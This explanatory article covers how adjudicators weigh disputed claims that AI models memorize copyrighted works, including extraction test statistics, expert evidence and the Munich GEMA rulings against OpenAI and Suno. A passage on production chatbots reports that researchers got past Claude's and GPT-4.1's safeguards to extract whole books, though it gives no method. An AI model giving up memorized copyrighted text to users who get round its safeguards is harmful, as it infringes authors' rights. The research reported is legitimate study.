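# How courts, regulators and standards bodies decide disputed technical claims about what AI models contain

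## Why claims about a model's contents are hard for a non-specialist to judge

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are produced by a statistical procedure called training. Judges now have to decide whether a finished model contains copies of novels or song lyrics, data protection agencies whether it contains personal data, and safety regulators whether it can carry out a dangerous task. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of copyright infringement. Most of them challenge the act of training. But in November 2025, courts in Munich and London each ruled on whether a model was itself a copy of works in its training data, and they reached opposite conclusions.

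The people with authority to settle such disputes (adjudicators, for short) can rarely check the answer themselves, so they depend on experts, who disagree. Some of the difficulty comes from how models work, and the rest predates computers.

### From training text to output

A language model consists of weights, also called parameters, and the code that runs them. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that together determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer stops after a very large number of these steps, and the weights then stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

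Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the unfinished sentence "The dog barked at the", an example from Lemley and Cooper, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It might assign 0.20 to "cat", 0.15 to "mailman" and almost nothing to "moon" (the figures are invented). A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the sentence should end the same way every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the sentence can end with "cat" on one run and "mailman" on the next, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

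In an ordinary text file, an engineer can point to the particular ones and zeros that are the text. That is generally impossible with an AI model's weights. Even the people who build a model typically don't know which pieces of training data it retains, or where. Lemley and Cooper stress that companies are not hiding this information.

Customers usually use a model as part of a system that also includes filters, search tools, standing instructions and an interface. If a company added a filter that blocked the word "cat", users would never see the word, but the model's weights would still give it a probability of 0.20 in the example of the barking dog. A test through a chatbot's website is therefore a test of the whole system, and failing to find something there is only weak evidence that the model doesn't contain it. Such a test can also wrongly suggest that a model contains something, because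 a chatbot with web search can print a newspaper article that was never in its weights.

### Three kinds of claim

Disputes about a model's contents mix up claims that need different evidence. Suppose the training text included the sentence "The dog barked at the cat." Researchers say a model has memorized that sentence if it is possible to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. They have several formal measures of memorization. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output memorized material, while regurgitation means any output of such material, whether or not the user wanted it.

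A capability claim is about what a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools and effort. The task might be finishing a sentence, translating it into Finnish or, in the cases that worry regulators, breaking into a company's network. The conditions matter because a model can fail a task with a poor prompt and pass it with a good one. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

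Some claims are about how a model represents information internally. While a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A researcher may claim that a certain pattern in these numbers carries the information that the sentence is about an animal, and that this pattern influences the next token. The output alone can't show whether the researcher is right, because two models could finish the sentence identically through different internal computations.

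A layperson can get much closer to checking some of these claims than others. Anyone can compare a model's printed output with a page of a novel, or see whether a program the model wrote runs or crashes. But a pattern of activations is visible only with a specialist's tools, and its meaning depends on the specialist's interpretation.

### What one success proves, and what failures don't

Two experiments that Lemley and Cooper describe show the problem. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download, generated a copy of the entire 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a novel known to be in Llama's training data, produced nothing close to the book's text, even with prompts of various lengths. It produced names of characters not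 mentioned in the prompt, but those could have come from reviews.

Although the Potter result shows that the book is in the model, the *Sandman Slim* result does not show that the other book is absent, because a different prompt, a different decoding procedure or more runs might have extracted it. If a prompt yields a memorized passage once in a thousand runs on average, a tester who makes a thousand runs still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. After three thousand failures in a row, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the rate for that prompt is below about one in a thousand, but would have learned nothing about prompts that nobody tried. Such low rates do occur. Lemley and Cooper report that, for many works, one verbatim extraction of fifty tokens may come with hundreds of outputs that are not verbatim. Capability tests have the same weakness, since a model may fail to break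 into a test network because either it or the tester lacked the skill.

If a model prints "The dog barked at the cat", that proves nothing about its training data, because the sentence is short and obvious. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a generative model has some non-zero probability of producing any text, including any copyrighted work. For a near-exact copy to count as evidence, its probability must therefore be high enough to rule out coincidence. Longer passages are less likely to appear by coincidence. If a model gave each correct next token a probability of 0.5, it would produce a complete fifty-token passage about once in a quadrillion runs. At 0.99 per token, it would do so in about three runs in five. The tester must also check that the prompt did not supply the passage and that the system did not look it up.

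Experts may still disagree about whether a model contains a "copy" of a work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) contends that existing methods of reconstructing data do not necessarily show that it does. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. Much of this disagreement is about the legal meaning of "copy", which further experiments on the model's weights would not settle. An adjudicator who does not separate the factual question from the legal one will end up asking engineers to define a statutory term.

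### Burden, standard and forum

Because absence is so hard to prove, the outcome of a dispute can depend heavily on who has to prove what. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator must be. In an ordinary American civil suit, the claimant usually carries the burden and must show that the claim is more likely true than not; a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An author who had to prove that Llama holds *Sandman Slim* would lose on the experiment above, and a developer who had to prove that it does not could lose on the same experiment.

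Rules about which evidence an adjudicator may hear can also favor one side. Some US states still admit a scientific method only if it has "general acceptance" in its field. Dillon observes in *Expertise on Trial* (2018) that a strict version of this test generally hurts plaintiffs, who carry the burden of proof and lose evidence they need. This is a real handicap when the methods are only a few years old. Scientists also cannot decide for a court how much confidence is enough. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in his thesis, *Valuing Reasons* (1997), that non-experts who rely on scientists must always make that practical judgment themselves.

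The forum matters too. In broad terms, and with much variation between countries:

| Adjudicator | Whom it binds | What it can order | Can it reopen a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The parties; rulings on law may also govern later cases | Damages, a halt to an activity, sometimes destruction of infringing copies | Rarely, once appeals are over |
| Regulator | Firms within its legal remit | Depending on the statute: disclosure, tests, fines, changes to a product | Often, if new evidence appears |
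| Standards body | Nobody directly, until a law or contract requires the standard | Nothing; it publishes definitions and test methods | Yes, by revising the standard |

A court's findings are meant to be final, but the methods for measuring memorization keep improving. Early work on extraction relied largely on greedy decoding. Repeated sampling later found memorized text that greedy decoding had missed, and Lemley and Cooper report that sampling also undercounts, because many outputs counted as failures are near-verbatim copies. A court that had relied on greedy decoding to find "no memorization" would have been stuck with that finding.

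### The novice and the two experts

*Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes the American lawyer Learned Hand, later a famous judge, who asked in 1901 how a jury can decide between two statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". The expert is in court because the jury is not competent in the matter. Saks (2023) cites a 1910 article that described "constant complaining and mistrust on the part of judges, juries and lawyers" toward expert witnesses. Judges are in much the same position as juries, and one federal appeals judge admitted in 1995 that he and his colleagues were "largely untrained in science". The US Supreme Court has nevertheless increasingly made judges responsible for deciding complex technical questions, according to Faigman in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*.

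Brewer's 1998 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, which Dillon summarizes, argued that legitimate verdicts require "intellectual due process", meaning that a court must not reach its findings of fact arbitrarily. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would violate this requirement even if the coin happened to be right. Brewer argued that when scientists disagree, non-experts can't assess the science themselves, and checking for lapses of logic such as self-contradiction catches only the crude ones. A persuasive manner has no particular connection with being right. Credentials help somewhat, but someone has to vouch for whoever issued them, and opposing experts often have equally good ones. Brewer concluded that a non-expert choosing between sincere experts with about equal credentials will on average do no better than a coin toss. His remedy was to give the decision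 to people with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon replies that no judge can be an expert in every field that comes to court.

Brewer's coin toss is the conclusion of an argument, not a measured result. It also applies only when a novice has nothing but the experts' own performance and papers to choose between them. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Each presents a different problem in a young field with many commercial ties.

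A novice can first look at the experts' arguments, but many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and may take this as an indirect sign that the first knows more. But a less knowledgeable expert can be coached to answer objections well, and a large AI developer can usually afford more preparation than a novelist can.

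With agreement, the catch is independence. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement strengthens the case for H by the factor

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

If a second finding would follow the first 80% of the time whether or not a claim is true, the second finding adds no evidence for the claim. This matters in research on memorization, which is a small field. Cooper co-wrote *The Files are in the Computer*, the article with Lemley, and several of the extraction studies that the article cites. Those works may all be right, but a judge shouldn't count each one as independent evidence. Experiments by unconnected teams on different models deserve more weight.

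Credentials are a limited guide to expertise because the field is young. A doctorate in machine learning shows general competence, but no long-established licence certifies skill in extracting text from a model or interpreting its activations. Some of the best practical experience comes from working at the companies whose models are in dispute.

A non-specialist has reason to ask who paid for a study. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap doesn't prove that anyone lied, since companies may have chosen to fund the more promising drugs. In the AI literature, Lemley discloses having represented defendants in three of the copyright cases discussed in the article with Cooper, and having no clients as of July 2026. Such disclosure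 is useful, but it is little help when both sides' experts have ties, and it doesn't reveal a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can't judge a prediction today that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there can check it on the day. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right shows knowledge even to people who lack it. But jurors can't go out and collect track records, and in AI the records are short and may concern models that have since been replaced. Some claims about models also can't be checked this way. A novice can see within minutes whether a model prints a book's first chapter as predicted, but no later event will confirm that the model contains no copy.

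An adjudicator need not wait for a record to build up, however. It can have the rival experts try their methods on models whose contents someone already knows, and see who gets the answers right. The novice's position is therefore partly a product of procedure, and procedures can be judged by the findings they produce. A reliable finding should pass five tests:

1. It agrees with ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the method, wherever such an answer exists. A method for detecting memorized text should find the dog sentence in a model deliberately trained to memorize it, and should not find it in a model that never saw it.
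2. Others can repeat it. They need the same weights, prompt and decoding procedure, and sometimes the same numerical settings, since a change in precision can alter which token ranks first.
3. Its error rate is known, both for reporting things that are absent and for missing things that are present. The US Supreme Court made "known or potential error rate" one of the factors for judging scientific evidence in *Daubert* (1993).
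4. The losing side could challenge it, which means seeing the method and the data, questioning the expert and, where possible, running a test of its own.
5. The adjudicator, or a successor, can revise it when a better method contradicts it.

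## How memorization is tested and what a test can prove

Whether a test finds memorized text correctly depends on what "memorized" means. *The Files are in the Computer* breaks the usual definition into four conditions: someone could (1) reconstruct from the model (2) an exact or nearly exact copy (3) of a substantial part (4) of a particular item in the training data. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a grainier, slightly shifted version of a photograph from its training set, which meets all four conditions. ChatGPT's pictures of Darth Vader having a bike accident in Telford don't, because there was no such picture to copy. (They may still infringe the copyright in the character, but that is a different complaint.)

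Any way of getting the material out satisfies the first condition, including ways that no customer could use. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw a comparison with Google Books, whose database held scans of every page of its books even though it permanently hid one page in ten from searchers. On this view, a model is a copy, in the copyright sense, of whatever it has memorized.

Two years later, Cooper reached a narrower conclusion with a different co-author, Lemley. They expect American courts to apply a functional test, under which only straightforward extraction shows that a model contains a copy. Being able to produce the text is not enough, since Microsoft Word can produce all of *Harry Potter* if someone types it in first. They use this test to sort works into three groups. Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because the text comes out the same way every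 time. It does not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, at least by current methods. In between are works that come out only once in hundreds or thousands of runs. For these, Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model probably holds the ingredients of a copy but not the copy itself, since the text comes into being only when the model generates it.

They acknowledge that this argument has a weakness. If a memorized passage appears once in a thousand runs, but each of the other 999 outputs had a probability of perhaps one in a hundred million, the memorized one clearly stands out. They fall back on the argument that a copy so hard to produce may be too trivial to infringe, which lawyers call *de minimis*. No court has yet faced that argument about a model, and an empirical study they cite of *de minimis* cases found that it usually fails.

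The two definitions call for different measurements. Under the first, a tester must show that a passage's probability is too high to be explained by chance, though it can still be very small. The second depends on how much work it takes to extract the text, which tools are used, and whether the text comes from the bare model or the product that customers use. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* goes further and proposes assessing only outputs. A court that orders "a test for memorization" without choosing among these approaches may get a precise result that is irrelevant to the question it has to decide.

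### The test, step by step

The usual test needs a model that the tester can download and run. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied it to whole books as follows:

1. Choose the passages. They took a window of 100 tokens at the start of the book, moved it forward ten characters, took another, and went on like this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping windows.
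2. Split each window into a prefix of 50 tokens and a target of 50, which is about 38 words.
3. Give the model the prefix and nothing else, and let it continue.
4. Compare the continuation with the target, token by token. One wrong comma is a failure, unless the tester decided beforehand to allow near misses.
5. Apply a threshold for length and, where the output varies from run to run, for how often the target must appear.

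In its older form the test uses greedy decoding, so each window gives a yes or a no. The probabilistic form measures how likely the target is. The model gives each correct token a probability, based on everything before it, and the probability of the whole target is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The chance of seeing the target at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. The last column below gives the n at which this chance reaches 0.95.

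| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 (P) | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing the target once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | about 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |

If the probability a model gives each token of a fifty-token passage falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the model becomes more than a hundred times less likely to produce the whole passage. Longer passages are also less likely to appear. At 0.90 per token, a model produces a 100-token passage about once in 38,000 runs, so a tester who insists on longer targets will miss more memorized text.

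If all n runs fail, the same formula lets the tester say with 95% confidence that P is below about 3/n, which is 0.5% after 580 failures and 0.003% after 100,000.

A tester who has the model's weights doesn't need to make all these runs. One pass of the real text through the model gives all fifty probabilities, and the tester multiplies them. Chatbot services typically don't reveal the probabilities, so an outsider has to count successes and pay for every attempt.

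In the book study, Cooper and colleagues counted a target as extracted if P was at least 0.1%. It often takes fewer than a thousand tries to extract a passage at that threshold. Beam search, a decoding procedure that follows several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds, can print such a passage on the first try if every alternative is less probable. This is awkward for the functional test, as Lemley and Cooper partly acknowledge in their footnotes, because better software can move a work from their middle group into the *Harry Potter* group without any change to the model.

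### Ruling out other explanations

A match between a model's output and a text is evidence of memorization only if nothing else explains it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes one control that addresses most other explanations. The tester runs the same procedure on comparable text that the model can't have memorized, usually because it was written after training ended, and measures how often the model produces that text too.

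A model can reproduce a guessable phrase it never saw in training, so a short match does not prove memorization. One study tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers published its training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. With targets of ten tokens, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was guessing. With targets of fifty tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the old passages and one of the 5,000 new ones, which turned out to have been in the training data. Several published studies relied on short matches and made no such comparison.

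The comparison also gives an error rate, which judges applying *Daubert* look for. The tester ranks the disputed passage among N control passages by probability. If k of the controls score at least as high, the result is

(1 + k) ÷ (N + 1).

A tester who claims memorization only when a passage beats all 5,000 controls will wrongly flag unseen text of the same kind at most 1/5,001 of the time, or 0.02%. But that rate applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 27,000 unseen passages should still expect around five false alarms. A passage that fails to beat the controls may still be in the model, and the rate doesn't measure how often the test misses such passages.

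It is easier to detect when a model is copying text from the prompt. A chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph in its prompt will usually do so, whether or not it was trained on that paragraph. The chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B repeated old and new passages equally well, so its successes with the old ones were no evidence of memorization. The prompt's role is harder to see when a program has optimized the prompt to produce one particular sentence. Earlier researchers had used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues reproduced that result, then used the method to make the model produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after its training ended.

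A tester can rule out a live web search by running downloaded weights on a computer with no internet connection. With a chatbot, the tester has to switch search off and trust that it is off. The tester can also check for search by asking for recent text, because a system that recites an article published that morning must have retrieved it.

The book study used two controls. The first was Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely quoted passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The second was a group of four books from 2025, too recent for the Llama models to have seen. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely passage apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability of about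 one in ten quadrillion. That is thirteen orders of magnitude below the 0.1% threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the passages that exceeded it.

The Phi 4 result also shows that a hit proves only that the model was trained on those words, not that they came from the claimant's book. A hit also doesn't prove which file the words came from. The researchers compared Llama's *Harry Potter* output with a British edition from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks on which Meta trained its Llama models. But Llama produced American spellings, which suggests that it was also trained on other copies. A claimant who must prove that a developer used one particular pirated file will need other evidence.

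Good controls can be hard to find. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a natural control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove such passages before using the book. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with recent mysteries by other writers, and should disclose that. In a dispute, an opposing expert should probably examine the choice of controls first.

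### What the tests found in books

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 open-weight models. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. Their main measure is coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted target. It depends heavily on the model, the book and the threshold, as these figures for three models trained on Books3 show:

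| Model | Book | Coverage at P ≥ 1% | At P ≥ 10% | At P ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
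| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

As with *Sandman Slim*, the models memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized more than any other model in the study, coverage of most books was below 2% at the 0.1% threshold. Only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from all of Books3 can be extracted from that model, yet it memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Both results are correct, so each side in a lawsuit can cite the one it prefers, but the average is almost no use for deciding a claim about a particular book.

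A court cannot infer much about how much of a book a model memorized from the fact that the developer used the book in training. Meta used Books3 to train every generation of Llama in the study, but the newer models typically memorized more than older ones of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% in models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Because memorization varies from book to book, the researchers doubt that class actions, in which many authors sue as one group, are suited to these claims.

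Newer methods have mostly raised the figures. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), from the same group, introduced a more efficient way to count passages that differ from the original by only a few tokens. Lemley and Cooper report that it found more near-verbatim than verbatim memorization. They also describe work by Xinyue Liu and colleagues, who trained models further on some books and found that the models would then print other books they had learned earlier. Because that procedure changes the weights, it is hard to call it straightforward extraction, though it arguably still counts as reconstruction under the four-part definition.

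### What a user could obtain

Recovering a whole book with the sliding-window test requires already having at least half of it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* objects that the book study extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting the model with passages from the same book. The paper contrasts this with a PDF reader, which can open any file without prior knowledge of its text. It also argues that an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has is not a copy, even though it holds as much information as an unencrypted one.

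Some of the book study's own results support them. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. An 800-token prefix is about 600 consecutive words, so a user would already need a copy of the book to type it in and get the next 38 words.

Lemley and Cooper reply that prompts affect when memorized text becomes visible, but not whether training put it there. They seem right about what the weights contain, because the prefix doesn't include the target, and 800-token prefixes from *Great Big Beautiful Life* still got nothing out of Llama beyond the copyright notice. The critics are right that a long-prefix test is weak evidence of what ordinary users can get. Cooper and colleagues themselves say that nobody would realistically extract a book this way.

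A model can memorize much more of a book than a tester could realistically extract by sampling. In their 2026 paper on controls, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author to set the threshold and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Some of the passages counted have a probability as low as 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, a tester would need almost seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of generating such a passage. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the share falls to 12.3% verbatim, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Two experts could therefore testify to 68.5% and 12.3% and both describe the same experiment accurately. The researchers now propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it beats the controls and can be generated within a realistic number of attempts, though someone must still decide what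 number is realistic.

Models can reproduce a few books with hardly any prompting. In the *Harry Potter* experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", used beam search, and fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt. They otherwise intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. They describe this as an extreme case.

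Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they don't simply continue a text and their developers add safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) supplied only the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok complied with plain requests, while Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got around their safeguards. From Claude, they recovered at least 94% of each of four books, two of them still in copyright.

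Ahmed and colleagues mainly report the single most successful run for each book, with settings that differ from model to model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies. They also chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. The study does establish that a product's safeguards can fail to keep a memorized book from a determined user, and that getting past them didn't take much effort on two of the four systems.

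Such a test can be difficult to repeat because a company can change or withdraw a product while a lawsuit is still going on. The researchers ran theirs in August and September 2025, and by late November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own chat interface. With downloaded weights, an expert can still check a result years later. There is also very little evidence about how often people get memorized text without trying to. Lemley and Cooper know of only two studies that come close to measuring this, both in very limited and controlled settings.

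## Courts that decided by comparing outputs with originals

The Munich judges who ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 compared screenshots of ChatGPT's answers with the original song lyrics, without using any of the probability tests described above. They decided that the only plausible explanation for the resemblance was that the model contained the lyrics. The same chamber used much the same method on a music generator in July 2026. The method is crude, but it can show that a model contains a work, at least if the developer admits having trained on that work. It provides very little evidence of how often users would get the work.

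### Nine lyrics and a few plain questions

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I). It claimed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT, contained the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

GEMA's lawyers ran the test themselves. They asked the chatbot for a song's lyrics by title, or for the song's chorus, first verse and second verse, and filed screenshots of the answers. With GPT-4o they used custom agents, versions of the chatbot that a paying customer can configure. They switched off web search in these agents and gave them a standing instruction describing the chatbot as an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely.

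The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), gets from these screenshots to a finding about the weights in five steps:

1. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on the nine lyrics.
2. Research has established that models can memorize training data. If the training data are known, a comparison with the outputs can reveal this, provided that the prompts are simple and the text is long enough.
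3. The outputs contained the lyrics in clearly recognizable form.
4. The prompts were too simple to have provoked them.
5. The lyrics were too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

The principle of free evaluation of evidence, in section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, allows German judges to reason this way. They decide whether the evidence as a whole convinces them that a factual claim is true, and they must give their reasons. No rule fixes how much weight a screenshot carries, and a party does not have to show a method's error rate first, as it might have to in an American court applying *Daubert*. But the judges must be certain enough to silence reasonable doubt for practical purposes, which is a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

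GEMA had also argued for prima facie proof, which lets a court infer a fact from the typical course of events instead of direct evidence. It said that if someone feeds lyrics into a system and the system then outputs them, the lyrics are typically stored in it. OpenAI replied that experience supports no such rule. The judges didn't rely on prima facie proof, because comparing the outputs with the original lyrics had already convinced them.

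For the second step, the court read research papers that GEMA had filed as exhibits, including a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues of extraction from GPT-2, a 2024 study of models that write computer code, and *The Files are in the Computer*. These three papers could show that memorization happens and that its likely main cause is repetition in the training data, but not that GPT-4o had memorized "Atemlos". That cause fits hit songs, whose words appear on many websites. The court also noted a more quantitative method, which measures how certain a model is of each token it produces, but treated it as a tool for cases where the training data are unknown. The method would have been useful here too. OpenAI's programming interface could return token probabilities, so the court could have measured the model's certainty instead of relying on an impression.

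### OpenAI's riddle

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user could do this, it submitted a riddle of thirteen questions, each with a one-word answer, and told the chatbot to join the answers into a sentence. One question asked for another word for "without breath", and another for six times six. A third asked for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. The answer, Neuer, also means "new". The last described an electrical device with rotor blades that moves air. The chatbot produced a string of words from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", another of the nine songs.

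The court thought OpenAI's riddle made GEMA's case more plausible. OpenAI had needed a long series of leading questions, which pointed away from the meaning of the songs, to get a couple of lines, while GEMA had got the lyrics by asking for them by title.

This seems right but incomplete. The riddle's prompt supplies every word in disguised form, and anyone can check that GEMA's questions did not. But the riddle did not test GEMA's questions, and OpenAI was well placed to run such a test. It could have asked the same models for the lyrics of songs released after training ended, which is the usual control. It could also have disclosed the probabilities that its models assigned to the nine lyrics.

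The judges did not discuss OpenAI's complaint about the "expert" instruction in their reasoning on memorization, where they treated the prompts as simple. The instruction contained no lyrics, so the words can't have come from it. But it may well have made the chatbot more likely to recite them, which matters for judging what an ordinary user would see.

### What the screenshots did and did not establish

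OpenAI had a stronger argument about accuracy. Almost all of the outputs contained mistakes, which OpenAI called hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up. For five songs, the outputs reproduced so much of the original that the court had no doubt about recognizing it. The outputs for the other four reproduced less of the originals. The chatbot gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" word for word and then invented a first verse. The court relied on four lines, 15 words in all, from Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer".

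GEMA said that the models held the full lyrics and that random sampling had introduced the errors. A tester could check this by turning off random sampling (greedy decoding), but there is no such test in the judgment. The court nevertheless wrote that the lyrics had passed "completely" into the model's parameters. For the four songs with patchy outputs, the screenshots show only that parts of the lyrics are in the models. That was enough for GEMA to win, since copying part of a work can also infringe.

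The argument from length is also stronger for some songs than for others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no memory of a song could guess each next word correctly half the time. It would get 15 words in a row right about once in 33,000 attempts, and 25 words about once in 34 million. Song lyrics rhyme and repeat themselves, and every line of the "Männer" passage starts with the same word, so the model might do better. Chance seems very unlikely to explain the matches with all nine songs. But the court did not estimate that probability, and a later court considering one short passage shouldn't assume that the same reasoning applies.

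The judges did not decide how memorization works. OpenAI had said that its models store no training data and that their parameters only reflect patterns learned from all of it. The court replied that it didn't matter whether this was called storing, copying or reflecting, because the model contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy although it discards part of the recording, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered across the file. The court did not require anyone to identify the particular parameters that encode "Atemlos".

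That was a sensible way to avoid a question the evidence could not answer. The two sides also disagreed little about the facts. OpenAI defined memorization as a model's ability to generate, in response to certain prompts, content identical to its training data. The court held that the ability to generate recognizable lyrics was enough for a copy. Most of the remaining dispute was about what German law means by reproduction, and the judges took a broad view close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's. They said a work can still be a copy when it is hard to get at, even if someone would need full access to the model's parameters.

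The judges made the finding on memorization from screenshots, exhibits and the parties' submissions. Their reasoning on memorization mentions no court-appointed expert. The judgment's statement of facts records secrecy orders and GEMA's request to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, but no request from either side for such an expert. However, the statement also incorporates the parties' written briefs by reference, so one side may have offered expert evidence there.

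On whether the outputs were repeatable, the court pointed to further screenshots for all nine songs, some from prompts that asked for guitar chords. These show that the outputs were not one-off events, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failures. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from the chatbot in Germany by the hearing in September 2025, so no one could simply enter the prompts again to check.

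### The best of 676 recordings

Suno, an American company, runs a program that turns a written request into a finished song. GEMA sued it over six pieces of music, including the music of "Atemlos", and won on 31 July 2026. Again there was no doubt about the training data, which contained all six. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, such as "Disco, late 70s" for "Rasputin". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Each prompt produced two recordings, and GEMA entered the same prompt again and again:

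| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings produced | One recording as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 0.3% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 3.6% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 6.3% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 0.4% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 4.2% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 | 12.5% |

From these 676 recordings, GEMA chose the one for each song that showed the infringement most strikingly. It disclosed this and said that the other prompts had also produced infringing music.

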